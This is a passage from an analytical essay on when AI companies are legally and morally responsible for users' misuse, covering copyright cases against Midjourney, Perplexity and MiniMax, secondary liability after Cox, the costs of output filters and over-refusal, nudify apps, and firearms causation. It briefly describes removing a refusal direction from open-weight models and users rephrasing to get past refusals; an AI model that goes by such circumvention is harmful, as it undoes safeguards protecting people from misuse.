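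| Model that alters a picture the user uploads | User | User | Unsettled, but closest to the photocopier |
| Model asked for Darth Vader by name | Maker, through training | User | Unsettled, but closer to video on demand |
| Model asked for "a space villain" that draws Darth Vader | Maker, through training | Not the user | Unsettled, but hardest to attribute to the user |

In the last two rows, a model differs from a photocopier because the user brings no picture to copy. Someone who types "Darth Vader" supplies a name, and the helmet, the cape and the panel of buttons on his chest come from what the model learned in training.

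The distinction in *Cartoon Network* between employees and machines is also less convincing for image generators. Once a Cablevision customer had picked a program, the content of the copy was fixed, whereas a request for an image of Darth Vader leaves the pose, the background and much else open. Neither an employee nor the user settles these details.

An image company can reply that it never selected Darth Vader. Netflix picks its films one by one, but an image company may train on billions of pictures without looking at most of them. Scalia had in mind a choice of particular works, so indiscriminate collection might not qualify. However, he was excusing businesses that leave the choice to their customers. A company that gathers everything it can find has still decided what its model learns from, and its customers had no part in that decision.

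The maker of an open-weight model has a better defense against a claim over outputs, because it doesn't operate the machine when someone runs the model at home. It has supplied something like a photocopier that already contains the means of drawing Darth Vader. A claim about its training of the model, or about the weights themselves, would therefore fit its conduct better than a claim that it made the picture.

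### A vending machine or an instrument

Disney and Universal sued the image-generation company Midjourney in June 2025. Their *Complaint for Direct Copyright Infringement and Secondary Copyright Infringement* (2025) likens the service to "a virtual vending machine" for unauthorized copies of their characters. One of its examples is a picture of Yoda that a user posted online with the one-word prompt "yoda". The studios seek up to $150,000 for each work infringed.

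The vending machine is a clever comparison because its customer also presses a button, yet nobody concludes that the customer made the chocolate bar. Someone using the comparison can therefore accept the point AI companies emphasize, that the user gives the command, and still direct attention to whoever stocked the machine.

In its answer, Midjourney (2025) denies that it is a vending machine and calls its platform "an instrument for user expression". It says it helps create images only at its users' direction, often through long experimentation. It also says the model synthesizes new pictures rather than retrieving stored ones, after learning from examples much as people learn to draw.

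Midjourney has a point about storage, since a vending machine holds finished goods while the model may hold no finished picture of Yoda. But that difference doesn't settle the copyright question, because an illustrator who draws a protected character from memory can infringe too. The comparison with human learning may even hurt Midjourney's case, because an illustrator who draws Yoda for a paying customer makes the picture herself, like the painter hired to portray the neighbor. Long experimentation describes Allen's 624 prompts well, but not a one-word prompt.

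Midjourney also shows users' pictures in a searchable gallery called Explore. The studios say that Midjourney curates the gallery and displays the prompts, which encourages other subscribers to make similar pictures. Midjourney admits that users' images may appear there but denies the rest. The studios may have an easier case here because of *VHT v. Zillow* (2019), a ruling by the federal appeals court whose decisions bind the court hearing the Midjourney case. It held a property website directly liable for displaying photographs that its moderators had selected for a searchable collection, but not for others that its system had handled automatically. If Midjourney's staff picked pictures of Yoda for the gallery, the company would have trouble attributing that display to users.

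The studios have a fallback argument in case Midjourney says that its subscribers are the "volitional actors" who make the copies. They claim that Midjourney is still liable for the subscribers' infringement because it chose the training data, can block prompts and profits from the service. This is a claim of secondary liability, which the Supreme Court narrowed in March 2026 in a case about an internet provider.

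In July Midjourney asked the judge to reject part of that fallback. It argued that a provider isn't liable for contributing to infringement merely because some users exploit its service for that purpose, according to MLex's *Midjourney moves for judgment against Disney, Warner's US copyright claims* (2026). Warner Bros. had brought its own suit, which the court combined with the first. The studios replied that the Supreme Court's decision still allows claims against companies that intentionally promote infringement, according to Law360's *Disney, Warner Fight AI Co.'s Bid To Trim Copyright Case*. If secondary liability becomes harder to prove, more will depend on who made the copy.

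The rulings so far concern evidence. Midjourney asked for every prompt the studios' lawyers had tried, including those whose outputs they left out of the complaint. In June 2026 the court refused because the unused prompts would reveal the lawyers' thinking. It added that they were a tiny part of the case, in which the parties planned to take a statistical sample of the tens of millions of subscriber prompts associated with the studios' works.

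Tushnet (2026), in *Midjourney can't force Disney to disclose the prompts it used*, objects that the ruling makes it harder to find out how difficult it was to get infringing pictures. That difficulty seems relevant to causation. If a lawyer needed 500 attempts to get a recognizable Yoda, the lawyer's persistence would explain more of the result than if the first attempt had worked. But a fair sample of subscribers' prompts would be better evidence than the lawyers' experiments, because it would show what happens when ordinary customers use the service.

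On 29 September 2026 a magistrate judge approved a procedure for Midjourney to hand over the images and videos used to train versions 4 to 8 of its models, according to PayAuthors' *Magistrate judge approves a protocol under which Midjourney must copy all image* (2026). These will go into cloud storage that the studios' lawyers control. The files may help show what Midjourney supplied and whether anyone there selected particular characters. The court has not yet decided whether Midjourney or its subscribers make the pictures.

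### Similar suits over outputs

The same studios have made more progress against MiniMax, the Chinese company behind the image and video generator Hailuo AI. In May 2026 Judge Stanley Blumenfeld Jr. refused to dismiss their claims, finding that they had plausibly alleged "widespread, intentional acts of direct and secondary infringement" (quoted in MLex, *Minimax fails to beat US copyright infringement claims by movie studios*, 2026).

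Loeb & Loeb's *Disney, Enterprises, Inc. v. Minimax* (2026) gives the allegations behind the ruling. The studios say that Hailuo's pictures often contain costumes, accessories and background details that the prompt didn't mention, which suggests that the user supplied only part of the content. MiniMax had also advertised the service with pictures of the studios' characters, including Disney's superheroes, so it is hard to say that only customers select those characters. The judge decided only that the studios' allegations were good enough for the case to proceed, so the ruling doesn't establish that an AI company makes every copy its users request.

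Perplexity, whose "answer engine" uses AI to answer questions with information from web pages, has relied on the volitional-conduct rule most openly. When *The New York Times* and the *Chicago Tribune* sued, it told the court that any infringing outputs came from users' queries and not from "any volitional conduct by Perplexity", according to Bloomberg Law's *Perplexity AI Seeks to Trim NYT, Chicago Tribune Copyright Suits* (2026). Perplexity especially blamed "highly atypical, litigation-driven" use. It had already made a similar argument against Encyclopaedia Britannica, and has since told a court that it isn't liable to CNN for automated responses.

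The argument relies on *Cartoon Network*. Spencer West's *Is Perplexity’s ‘no volition’ copyright strategy a clever legal shield* notes that courts had not previously evaluated the argument for a generative search engine. Perplexity's position looks weaker than Cablevision's. Cablevision's customer picked a program by name, but someone who asks Perplexity why egg prices have risen may not know that a relevant *Times* article exists, so they can hardly have selected it. The comparison is much closer if the user pastes in the article's address and asks for the full text.

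How often copying happens in ordinary use may affect these arguments. In the consolidated copyright cases against OpenAI in New York, the company counted 24 verbatim reproductions in 20 million chat logs, according to PPC Land's *OpenAI and Microsoft ask judge to end 10.8 million article copyright case* (2026). That is about one in 830,000. At that rate, users plausibly had to do something unusual to get a copy. But the figure leaves out close paraphrases, and it can't be applied to image generators, whose users often ask for famous characters by name.

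Chinese courts have also disagreed about when a provider is responsible. *China GenAI Litigation Update* (2026) describes one approach that requires fault or active involvement and considers how much control the provider had over users' inputs and the outputs. This brings Chinese law closer to the American concern with causation, although the American rule does not require fault.

None of these rules measures moral blame. A child who asks for a picture of Yoda to hang on a bedroom wall has done nothing very wrong, even if a court would call the child the copier.

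### Copying machines that refuse

Photocopiers aren't always as passive as Scalia's comparison suggests. Many color copiers refuse to copy banknotes. In 2002 Markus Kuhn, a computer scientist at Cambridge, worked out that one of these machines was reacting to a pattern of five small circles, which central banks print on many notes. He named the pattern the EURion constellation because he found it on euro notes and it looked a little like Orion.

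Image editors have similar safeguards. Adobe added banknote detection to Photoshop in 2003, using software from a group of central banks, and customers soon found that the program wouldn't open some pictures of money. Some complained, with reason. American law allows color pictures of banknotes if they are one-sided and much smaller or larger than the real thing, so the software could block a picture that a designer had a lawful use for.

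So people can reasonably expect a tool to block some uses. Manufacturers have sold tools that block copies of money for decades, and most customers have never noticed. But the example doesn't prove that every toolmaker has a duty to install such safeguards, since Adobe cooperated voluntarily. Being able to prevent a copy is also different from making one, and courts didn't start treating photocopier companies as counterfeiters once their machines could detect money.

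Politicians have proposed going further with 3D printers, which build solid objects from digital designs. In January 2026 New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, proposed requiring manufacturers to equip printers with technology that blocks them from making guns and gun parts. Lawmakers in Washington State and California introduced bills with the same aim early that year. These proposals show that some politicians think a general-purpose machine should block certain jobs, but they don't show that the technology works.

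Gun parts are much harder to recognize than money. A central bank issues only a few designs and can print a mark on each one for machines to find. People who design illegal guns don't want the parts detected, and they can change a part's shape or divide it into pieces. A short metal or plastic tube might belong to a gun or to a garden sprinkler. Owners can also replace the software on many 3D printers, much as someone with an open-weight model can remove its filters.

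Midjourney admits that it blocks nudity and certain violent content and can moderate prompts, and that it has no measures specific to the studios' works. It argues that it "cannot know" whether a particular image infringes unless the copyright owner notifies it and it learns how someone is using the image. A picture of Darth Vader, for example, might be fan art or political satire. This is a reasonable objection to blocking every picture of him, since infringement is hard to judge and a block would also affect lawful users, but it doesn't show that an image generator can't refuse requests.

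The studios cite Midjourney's existing filters as proof that it controls its outputs. If courts accepted any filter as proof that the company makes the copies, a company could, perversely, reduce its legal risk by filtering nothing. Goranin considers how precautions might affect volitional conduct. Courts could sensibly consider what the user did to get around them. A user who can't get Darth Vader by name and spends an hour describing his helmet and cape until the model draws him does more to cause the copy than someone who gets him by typing his name.

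Some harmful requests are almost as easy to recognize as a banknote. A filter can look for "Darth Vader" in a prompt, and image-matching software can look for his helmet in the output. A filter may not be able to tell whether a colleague has consented to a nude picture, but the provider can refuse all such pictures of real people. An invented fraud conviction in a biography is much harder to catch because nothing in the text distinguishes it from a real one, so the provider would have to check the facts.

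## Video recorders and the defence of lawful uses

If a court decides that Midjourney's subscribers make the pictures of Yoda, Midjourney may still be liable for helping them. Its natural defense is that its service has many lawful uses. Makers of video recorders and file-sharing software have used the same defense, and the American rule on when it succeeds comes from patent law.

### From oil lamps to file sharing

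*Wallace v. Holmes* (1871) concerned a patented oil lamp that combined a new burner with a glass chimney. The defendants sold the burner alone and left their customers to buy chimneys elsewhere. A federal court still held them liable for their part in the infringement, because the burner was useless without a chimney.

Under the current patent statute, a seller is liable for supplying a component it knows to be "especially made or especially adapted" for infringement. The statute exempts staple articles of commerce, ordinary products with substantial lawful uses, such as a glass chimney that fits many lamps. If a patent owner could sue everyone whose glass or screws ended up in an infringing lamp, the patent would give the owner control over the trade in glass and screws as well as the invention. Under a separate provision, anyone who actively induces infringement is liable, whatever the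 product.

The copyright statute has no such provisions. For decades the Supreme Court has treated the two areas in parallel and often borrowed from patent law, according to Patently-O's *Knowledge Isn't Enough* (2026). The main American rule on dual-use tools therefore came from an argument by analogy.

In *Sony v. Universal* (1984), Universal and Disney sued Sony because people were using its Betamax video recorder to copy television programs. An appeals court found Sony liable, but the Supreme Court reversed by five votes to four. It held that recording a program at home to watch later was lawful. Selling a recorder "capable of substantial noninfringing uses" was therefore not contributory infringement, which means helping or encouraging someone else to infringe. Some program makers didn't object to the recordings. Fred Rogers, who presented a children's program, was happy for families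 to tape it, and a ban on the Betamax would have let Universal prevent them from doing so.

The Court also noted that Sony's only contact with the people using its recorders was at the moment of sale. After that, Sony couldn't allow one recording and stop another. An AI provider that handles every request on its own computers remains in contact with its users and can allow some requests and refuse others.

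The defendants in *MGM v. Grokster* (2005) gave away software that let people share files of any kind directly between their computers. A study for the film and music companies found that nearly 90% of the files available were copyrighted. The defendants had advertised to former users of Napster, a music-sharing service that had lost a copyright case. They hadn't tried to filter out infringing files, and their advertising income rose as more people used the software.

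The Supreme Court held unanimously that a company that promotes its product for infringement is liable for the resulting infringement, even if the product also has lawful uses. Under this rule, lawful uses stop a court from inferring bad intent from the nature of the product alone, but they don't cancel other evidence of it. The Court added that failing to filter wouldn't be enough for liability by itself. The justices disagreed on whether Grokster's software had enough lawful uses to satisfy the Sony rule. Justice Stephen Breyer thought a lawful share of 10% was enough, since only about 9% of Betamax recordings had been of the kinds of programs whose owners might well have consented. Justice Ruth Bader Ginsburg thought the evidence of lawful use was too thin.

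### Knowing without intending

The U.S. Supreme Court's *Cox Communications, Inc. v. Sony Music Entertainment* (2026) concerned an internet provider with about six million subscribers. In roughly two years, a firm working for record companies sent Cox 163,148 notices identifying connections that people had used to share music illegally. The record companies complained that Cox had cut off only 32 subscribers for infringement in that time, but hundreds of thousands for not paying their bills. Cox replied that its warnings and suspensions had ended 98% of the identified infringement. A jury awarded the companies $1 billion for 10,017 works, or almost $100,000 per work.

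On 25 March 2026 all nine justices agreed that Cox was not liable for contributing to its subscribers' infringement. Justice Clarence Thomas, writing for seven of them, held that a provider is liable only if it intended people to use its service for infringement. A copyright owner can show this intent only by proving that the provider induced the infringement, as Grokster did, or tailored its service to infringement, meaning that the service has no "substantial" or "commercially significant" lawful use. A provider isn't liable merely because it knew about infringement and did too little to stop it.

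Thomas explained that the Court was reluctant to go beyond its precedents because the Copyright Act doesn't expressly make anyone liable for another person's infringement. This reason concerns how far judges should extend a statute. It doesn't imply that Cox behaved well, so an AI company can't use the case to show that a supplier who knowingly serves wrongdoers is morally innocent. The rule is closer to Kutz's account of complicity than to Lepora and Goodin's, because an indifferent supplier isn't liable however much it knows.

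Justice Sonia Sotomayor, joined by Justice Ketanji Brown Jackson, agreed only with the result. She pointed out that under the majority's rule an internet provider could sell a connection, without risking liability, to a customer who says his last provider cut him off for piracy. She would have left other kinds of liability available, including aiding and abetting, which requires an intent to help the wrongdoing succeed. In her view, a court can sometimes infer that intent from knowledge, as when someone hands over a gun knowing for certain the recipient will use it to shoot a person.

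Under Sotomayor's approach, Cox was not liable because it didn't know enough. A notice identified a connection, but the person sharing music might have been anyone in the household or a neighbor with the Wi-Fi password. The provider of a hosted model often knows much more, since it can link the words of a request to a particular account. Sotomayor's approach could therefore make an AI company liable where an internet provider would not be. Under the majority's rule, that extra knowledge makes no difference by itself.

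Sotomayor took the test for aiding and abetting partly from *Twitter v. Taamneh* (2023). A gunman acting for ISIS had killed 39 people at an Istanbul nightclub, and relatives of one victim sued Twitter, Facebook and Google for letting the group use their platforms. The Supreme Court asked whether the companies had consciously and culpably taken part in the attack to help it succeed. It unanimously rejected the claim because they had given ISIS no special treatment and hosting its posts was only remotely connected to the shooting.

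*Taamneh* is more flexible than *Cox* because it lets courts weigh how much a defendant knew against how directly it helped. It is also a better guide to harms outside copyright. A woman who sues over a sexual deepfake doesn't have to satisfy *Cox*, which interprets copyright law. An AI company could argue, as Twitter did, that it treated all its users alike, but its computers generated the picture, so it was much closer to the harm than Twitter was to the shooting.

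### What Cox leaves open for AI companies

*Cox* limits secondary liability and leaves direct liability alone. If a court finds that an AI company itself made a copy, in training or in generating an output, it doesn't matter how many lawful uses the model has. Cooper and Grimmelmann (2024), in *The Files are in the Computer*, had already made this point about the Sony rule, which has never protected direct infringers. They were answering companies such as Microsoft, which had told a court that copyright law was "no more an obstacle to the LLM than it was to the VCR". (An LLM is a large language model.)

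Cooper and Grimmelmann give two reasons for doubting the comparison. The first is that a video recorder leaves the factory with no films inside it, whereas a model that has memorized a work is, in their view, legally a copy of that work. The London court in the Getty case rejected a similar claim under English law, while the Munich court accepted one about song lyrics. The second reason, which applies however courts define a copy, is that a Betamax records *Bride of Frankenstein* as well as it records Fred Rogers, but a model is better at reproducing works it has memorized than other works. Unlike Sony, which had no influence over which programs its machines could record, an AI company has a great deal of influence over what its model can reproduce.

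Claims about a company's own copying have continued since *Cox*. In *Strike 3 Holdings, LLC v. Meta Platforms, Inc* (2026), a judge in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California refused in June 2026 to dismiss a suit alleging that Meta had downloaded adult films to train AI models. In a dispute about songs on Meta's social networks, a court let the direct infringement claim proceed on allegations that Meta had reproduced and stored 243 compositions, according to Loeb & Loeb's *Eight Mile Style LLC et al v. Meta Platforms Inc. et al* (2026).

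Secondary claims have become harder to bring. In October 2025 a court let music publishers pursue Anthropic over song lyrics in the outputs of its chatbot Claude because, according to Loeb & Loeb's *Concord Music Group, Inc. v. Anthropic PBC* (2025), they had plausibly alleged that Anthropic knowingly allowed these outputs and benefited financially from them. After *Cox*, knowingly allowing them would no longer be enough for contributory infringement. Ochoa's *U.S. Supreme Court Narrows Secondary Liability in Copyright Law* (2026) says the majority seemingly rejected the old standard of knowledge plus a material contribution. By July 2026 more plaintiffs were dropping contributory claims against AI companies, according to *Cox Communications decision continues to wipe out contributory infringement claims* (2026), a post on ChatGPT Is Eating the World, a site that tracks these suits.

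Allegations of encouragement can still succeed. Within weeks of *Cox*, Nanonoble, a Singapore company that Disney had sued together with MiniMax, argued that the decision defeated the contributory claims against it (Robertson, *AI companies lean on Cox opinion in seeking dismissal*, 2026). The judge still let the secondary claims go ahead in May, and MiniMax's advertisements featuring the studios' characters are the kind of evidence that *Grokster* made important. Midjourney, by contrast, argues in its July motion that it neither displayed copyrighted material nor encouraged users to produce it (Mealey's, *Discovery Ruling, Post-Cox Claim Viability Briefed In Midjourney AI Case*, 2026).

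A case against the chipmaker NVIDIA raises the question of whether to consider a whole product or only part of it. NVIDIA supplies a toolkit for building language models, and a group of authors alleged that the toolkit included scripts, or short programs, for downloading and preparing a dataset that contained pirated books. According to Frankfurt Kurnit's *How Courts Are Starting to Apply Cox* (2026), NVIDIA compared the whole toolkit to Cox's internet service. The judge considered only the scripts and found it plausible that they had no lawful use.

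This approach makes it harder for a company to hide a harmful feature inside a useful product. But if courts applied it too broadly, no general tool would be safe, since one could describe the Betamax as a machine for recording Universal's films with some other functions attached. Courts could sensibly limit the approach by considering a feature separately only if the company designed it separately and could remove it without spoiling the rest of the product. The scripts would probably meet that condition, but the Betamax's ability to record Universal's films wouldn't.

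Courts also disagree about companies that ignore complaints. Frankfurt Kurnit describes a suit by a photographer who said that Twitter had done nothing about more than 100 notices. The judge let the suit proceed, reasoning that Cox, by contrast, had at least tried to discourage infringement. That reasoning is hard to reconcile with the majority's statement that knowledge and insufficient action aren't enough. In a case about karaoke machines, another court held that eBay didn't induce infringement by knowingly leaving listings up (Goldman, *eBay Defeats Contributory Copyright Claim*). Midjourney has said that it can't know whether a picture infringes until the copyright owner tells it. If the eBay ruling is right, Midjourney might escape contributory liability even after the owner has told it.

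*Cox* also left unchanged vicarious liability, another kind of secondary liability, which applies to a company that profits directly from infringement it has the right and ability to supervise. Cox avoided it because its subscribers paid the same monthly fee whatever they did online. An AI provider can supervise its users much more closely than Cox could, and if it charges per image, it earns money from each infringing image.

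### Why lawful uses should excuse harmful ones

Grimmelmann and Widder, in *Moral and Legal Responsibility for General-Purpose Technologies*, ask why it should matter that a technology with harmful uses also has other uses. They identify six factors that explain when an appeal to generality is persuasive, and use them to analyze generative AI. Such an appeal is odd if it means that good uses make up for bad ones. A surgeon who has saved a hundred patients isn't entitled to poison one, and if someone uses a model to make a fake nude of a woman, she is harmed no less because other customers used it to plan a holiday.

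Lawful uses are a better excuse when a supplier can't prevent the harmful uses without losing the lawful ones, as with the Betamax. A seller can also infer little about a particular buyer's intentions from the purchase of a general-purpose product, so the seller of a kitchen knife usually knows less than the seller of a lock-picking kit. Both considerations depend on what the supplier can prevent and what it knows, so they may apply to one general-purpose product and not to another.

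The staple article rule was originally meant to stop patent and copyright owners from using their rights to control trade in other people's products. That reason applies less well to deepfake claims, because someone who sues over a deepfake has no such right to extend and gains no control over the market for image generators. She might still ask for a remedy that would hurt lawful users, but that is a reason to choose the remedy carefully rather than to deny her one.

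Some writers argue that the law should regulate the uses of AI, not the technology itself. In 2024 the computer scientist Andrew Ng opposed a Californian AI safety bill by comparing AI models to electric motors, which can go into a blender, a dialysis machine or a guided bomb. If motor makers were liable for every harmful use, he argued, they would close down or make motors too small to be useful. Jeremy Howard, an AI researcher quoted in Willison (2024), makes the same argument using the examples of web browsers, calculators and word processors. He adds that under such liability, only big businesses with well-funded legal teams could create general tools.

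*A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) goes further, saying that all providers of such basic technologies already have significant or near-total protection from liability for misuse. This argument rests partly on existing practice, and some of the protection is conditional. The Congressional Research Service's *Supreme Court Limits Secondary Copyright Liability for Internet Service Providers* (2026) explains, for example, that a 1998 statute lets internet companies avoid secondary copyright liability if they meet requirements such as adopting a policy of cutting off repeat infringers.

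The motor comparison works best for the maker of an open-weight base model, who supplies a component and doesn't know what others will build with it. It is much weaker for a company that runs a finished chatbot or image service, which by Ng's own distinction is an application, more like the blender than the motor. A model can also refuse some requests and fulfill others, while motor makers and paint manufacturers have no way to block only the harmful uses of their products.

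*Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think* (2024) applies to generative AI what the computer scientist Ed Felten calls the "Fallacy of the Almost-General-Purpose Computer", the mistake of thinking that one could build a computer that does everything except harmful things. There is no reliable way to stop a computer from ever being used to infringe copyright or design a dangerous molecule without giving up much of the flexibility that makes it useful. This is a good objection to a law that requires companies to prevent all misuse, but it doesn't excuse a company for omitting a filter that would stop most of one kind of misuse with little effect on other users.

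### Counting a filter's mistakes

Suppose a hosted model receives 100 million requests and 0.1% of them, or 100,000, are harmful. A filter stops 90% of the harmful requests but also blocks 0.5% of the lawful ones by mistake. The results are

100,000 × 0.9 = 90,000 harms prevented

99,900,000 × 0.005 = 499,500 lawful requests blocked.

The filter therefore blocks about 5.6 lawful requests for each harm it prevents. It classifies the great majority of both lawful and harmful requests correctly, but there are so many lawful requests that even a small error rate blocks many of them. Only about 15% of the requests it blocks are harmful, so a provider that closed the account of everyone it blocked would mostly be punishing innocent people.

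Whether the provider should use the filter depends on what each kind of error costs. If a harmful output does *H* units of damage and a wrongful refusal costs *C*, the filter does more good than harm when

90,000 × *H* > 499,500 × *C*, or *H* > 5.55 × *C*.

This condition is easy to meet for sexual pictures of real people. If the filter wrongly blocks a holiday photograph as pornography, the user loses a few minutes, while the victim of a fake nude may suffer for years. It is less clear whether pictures of Darth Vader meet the condition, since one unlicensed birthday card probably costs Disney very little. The balance could go the other way for medical questions. If a nurse checking a prescription asks how much of a drug is fatal, a refusal might endanger a patient.

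The numbers also depend on how easily the filter can tell harmful requests from others, and on how common harmful requests are. In each row of the table, the filter stops 90% of harmful requests.

| Share of requests that are harmful | Lawful requests wrongly blocked | Harms prevented | Lawful requests blocked | Lawful requests blocked per harm prevented |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.5% | 90,000 | 499,500 | 5.6 |
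| 0.1% | 0.01% | 90,000 | 9,990 | 0.1 |
| 0.001% | 0.5% | 900 | 499,995 | 556 |

The second row might describe a filter for a narrow, recognizable category, such as requests to undress the person in an uploaded photograph. Such a filter makes so few mistakes that the provider can hardly use its lawful customers as an excuse for not having it. The third row describes rarer misuse that is hard to recognize, for which the excuse is much better unless each harm is very grave.

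The calculation treats every blocked request as a harm prevented, although some users will rephrase the request or go to another service. It also adds together losses that fall on different people. Lawful users benefit from a permissive service, while the colleague in the fake nude gets nothing from it and never agreed to the risk. This seems a good reason to give her injury more weight than its size alone would suggest.

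Companies hold most of the data needed for such a calculation. Cooper and Grimmelmann point out that outsiders can count infringing videos on YouTube because the videos are public, but a model's outputs usually go only to the person who asked for them. A company that wants to rely on its lawful uses should therefore be willing to show how common harmful uses are and what its filters get wrong.

Users of an open-weight model can remove any filter, so the same comparison of costs applies to the precautions the maker can take before release.

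### Tools built for abuse

"Nudify" apps turn an ordinary photograph of a clothed person, usually a woman, into a realistic naked picture. A filter against fake nudes would be useless to the seller because it would block nearly everything the app is for. The wording in *Cox* requires a lawful use that is substantial or commercially significant, so it would not be enough that adults might use the app on pictures of themselves. Even if the app had such a use, an advertisement inviting customers to undress their classmates would be evidence of inducement.

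*Between Randomness and Arbitrariness* (2024) proposes a similar exception for copyright. It considers making users liable for infringing outputs while a strong version of the Sony rule protects companies. It suggests that courts could still hold liable anyone who publishes a model trained or fine-tuned to be good at infringing. By the same reasoning, a person who fine-tunes a general image model to undress people can't use the defence available to the original model's developer.

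Legislators have taken different approaches to AI image tools. Britain's Crime and Policing Bill, introduced in February 2025, proposed an offense of making, possessing or supplying an AI tool made or adapted to create child sexual abuse images. The offense is close to the patent rule about components especially made or adapted for infringement, and it would not cover general image models. The American TAKE IT DOWN Act, signed in May 2025, restricts the publication of images and doesn't ban the apps used to make them. It made it a crime to publish intimate images of identifiable people without their consent, including AI-generated ones, and gave platforms until May 2026 to set up a process for removing them within 48 hours of a valid request.

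In October 2025, California extended its law on deepfake pornography to cover businesses that help such services operate. If a business receives evidence of a service's conduct and keeps supplying it for more than 30 days, the law presumes that the business is knowingly helping. This is much like the liability for knowing supply that the majority in *Cox* refused to create. The majority based its refusal on what Congress had written in the Copyright Act, so the decision is not an argument against legislatures creating such liability for other harms.

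The Minnesota ban that Musk's company challenged applies to any app or website that lets users make such pictures. A law based on what a service lets people do is harder to evade than one based on what its maker designed it for, since the seller of a nudify app could add a tool for retouching landscapes and call the result a general-purpose editor. It also puts a greater burden on companies whose products really are general-purpose, because they have to find and block the forbidden use. The provider of a hosted model can do that fairly well. The maker of an open-weight model can't block the use once a stranger has turned the model into a nudify app, and legislators have to decide whether the law should apply to the maker as well as to the stranger.

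## Firearms: a wrongdoer between the maker and the harm

Gun makers can also point to lawful uses of their products, such as hunting, but their best-known defense is that somebody else pulled the trigger. The slogan "Guns don't kill people, people kill people" combines two claims. The causal claim is that a killer's free decision breaks the causal link between the maker and the death. The moral claim is that a gun has no values of its own, so only the person who uses it can do wrong. An AI company can make either claim when someone uses its chatbot to prepare an attack.

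### Whether a later crime breaks the chain

The legal philosophers H. L. A. Hart and Tony Honoré gave the causal claim its classic defense in *Causation in the Law* (1959). In one of their examples, a man throws a lit cigarette into bracken, which catches fire. If an ordinary breeze carries the flames to a forest, he has caused the forest fire. But if the flames are dying and a stranger deliberately pours gasoline on them, Hart and Honoré hold that the stranger caused the forest fire and the smoker didn't, although in both cases the forest wouldn't have burned without the cigarette. They argue that when we trace a harm back to its cause, we normally stop at a free, deliberate and informed act by someone who meant to bring about the harm.

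The argument that a person's free and informed act breaks the chain of causation gives a gun maker a good defense in a planned murder, but not in an accident where a small child finds a loaded gun. It would also protect AI companies in some cases and not others. Someone who has already decided on an attack and asks a chatbot for help acts freely and knows what they are doing. But if someone attacks a relative because a chatbot has encouraged a delusion, they are badly misinformed, so it is harder to say that their act breaks the chain.

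Hart and Honoré accept that people can be responsible for another person's free act without having caused the harm in this sense, for example by persuading the other person to do it or by providing an opportunity they had a duty not to provide. In the English case *Stansbie v Troman* (1948), a decorator working alone in a house went out for wallpaper and left the door unlocked, and a thief came in and stole some jewelry. The thief acted freely, but the court held the decorator liable because the possibility of theft is the reason for locking a door. Under a similar principle in American law, someone else's crime doesn't excuse a careless person if the likelihood of that crime is what made the act careless.

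This is a good reply to the causal claim. If a shop sells a gun to a man who has just threatened his neighbor, the shooting is exactly what the shop should have worried about. But the reply works only if the supply was careless, and most gun sales aren't. So a supplier isn't cleared just because a criminal acted last, or liable just because crime was predictable.

AI companies would have trouble calling violent misuse unforeseeable, since they train their models to refuse requests for help with it. They can still argue that they took reasonable care, and that no reasonable precaution would have stopped the user who got past their safeguards.

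### Whether a tool can have values

The philosopher Joseph Pitt defended the moral claim in a 2014 essay that takes its title from the slogan. Pitt holds that to value something is to prefer a state of affairs and act on that preference, which only people can do. He grants that people's values influence every stage of design, but he sees no way to say whose values a product contains, because so many people contribute to it, each with their own aims. He argues that we find only materials and dimensions when we inspect the finished object.

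A model trained to refuse some requests is a hard case for Pitt. We can't see a preference in the weights, but we can compare how often two models refuse the same request. Arditi and colleagues found in 2024 that refusal in 13 open-weight chat models depended largely on a single direction, or pattern, in their internal activity. When the researchers removed it, the models complied with harmful requests. Pitt could reply that the pattern is only a mechanism that carries out the company's wishes, as a lock does for a homeowner. That may be right, but if the values belong to people, then the people who decided what the model would refuse are answerable for those decisions. Likewise, a slogan that blames people rather than guns doesn't exempt the people who make guns.

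The sociologist Bruno Latour rejected both the slogan "guns don't kill people, people kill people" and the opposite view that guns kill. In *Pandora's Hope* (1999) he argued that a person holding a gun is a different agent from the same person without one, and that a gun in someone's hand is different from a gun in a drawer. A man who only meant to hurt someone may end up killing them because he has a gun. On this view the person and the gun act together. Similarly, an angry person with a compliant chatbot may turn a vague grievance into a plan, while the same person with a chatbot that refuses may give up or get help. Latour's description seems accurate but is of little use for assigning blame. A court can't punish a combination of a person and a chatbot, and his theory offers no way to decide how much of the responsibility belongs to the company that made the chatbot.

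The political theorist Langdon Winner argued in *Do Artifacts Have Politics?* (1980) that a design can favor some people over others. One of his examples is the low bridges over the parkways of Long Island. According to a biography of the planner Robert Moses, he had them built low to keep out buses and the poor and Black New Yorkers who depended on them. Historians have disputed this, partly because the parkways banned buses anyway. Winner also discusses a tomato harvester that suited large farms and drove most small growers out of the business, although nobody had planned this. Refusal training can have unplanned effects too. A model that refuses every question about violence frustrates attackers, but also crime novelists and people trying to understand a threat they have received. Its maker may not have intended this, but can find out and correct it.

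Ibo van de Poel and Peter Kroes replied to Pitt in *Can Technology Embody Values?* (2014). They distinguish the values that designers intend, those that a product embodies, and those that people realize by using it. A product embodies a value only if someone designed it to serve that value and the design can do so. A sea dike embodies safety because engineers built it to protect people from floods and it can. By this standard, a model trained to refuse dangerous requests embodies safety if the training works. If a user can get around the refusals by rephrasing the question, the company intended safety but didn't build it in. Someone who strips the refusals from an open-weight model has made a different product and is responsible for it.

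Van de Poel and Kroes' account is more useful for assigning blame because it connects a product's values to what its designers tried to do and whether they succeeded. It also avoids treating every model without refusals as malicious, since its maker may not have designed it for harm. But a company can be to blame for a product that embodies no bad values. A manufacturer that builds a ladder from rotten wood is careless even though it didn't design the ladder to collapse.

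### Gun makers before the gun statute

Negligence suits against gun makers often fail because courts find that the makers owed the victims no duty of care. In *Hamilton v. Beretta Corp* (2001), a New York Court of Appeals case, shooting victims and relatives claimed that handgun makers had distributed their products so carelessly that they supplied an illegal market. One victim, Stephen Fox, couldn't identify the maker of the gun that disabled him because nobody ever found the gun. A jury decided that 15 of the 25 makers on trial had been careless. It awarded Fox and his mother $4 million, but the three makers held responsible had to pay only in proportion to their shares of the national handgun market, or about $522,000 in all.

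The Court of Appeals, answering questions from a federal court, held that the makers owed the victims no duty of care in marketing and distribution. If they did, any of the thousands of victims of gun violence could sue. A gun also usually passes through a distributor, a shop and several owners, perhaps including a thief, before a criminal uses it. The victims hadn't shown that different marketing would have prevented their injuries. The reforms they wanted would have cut off many honest dealers, and there was no evidence that those dealers supplied more criminals than others did.

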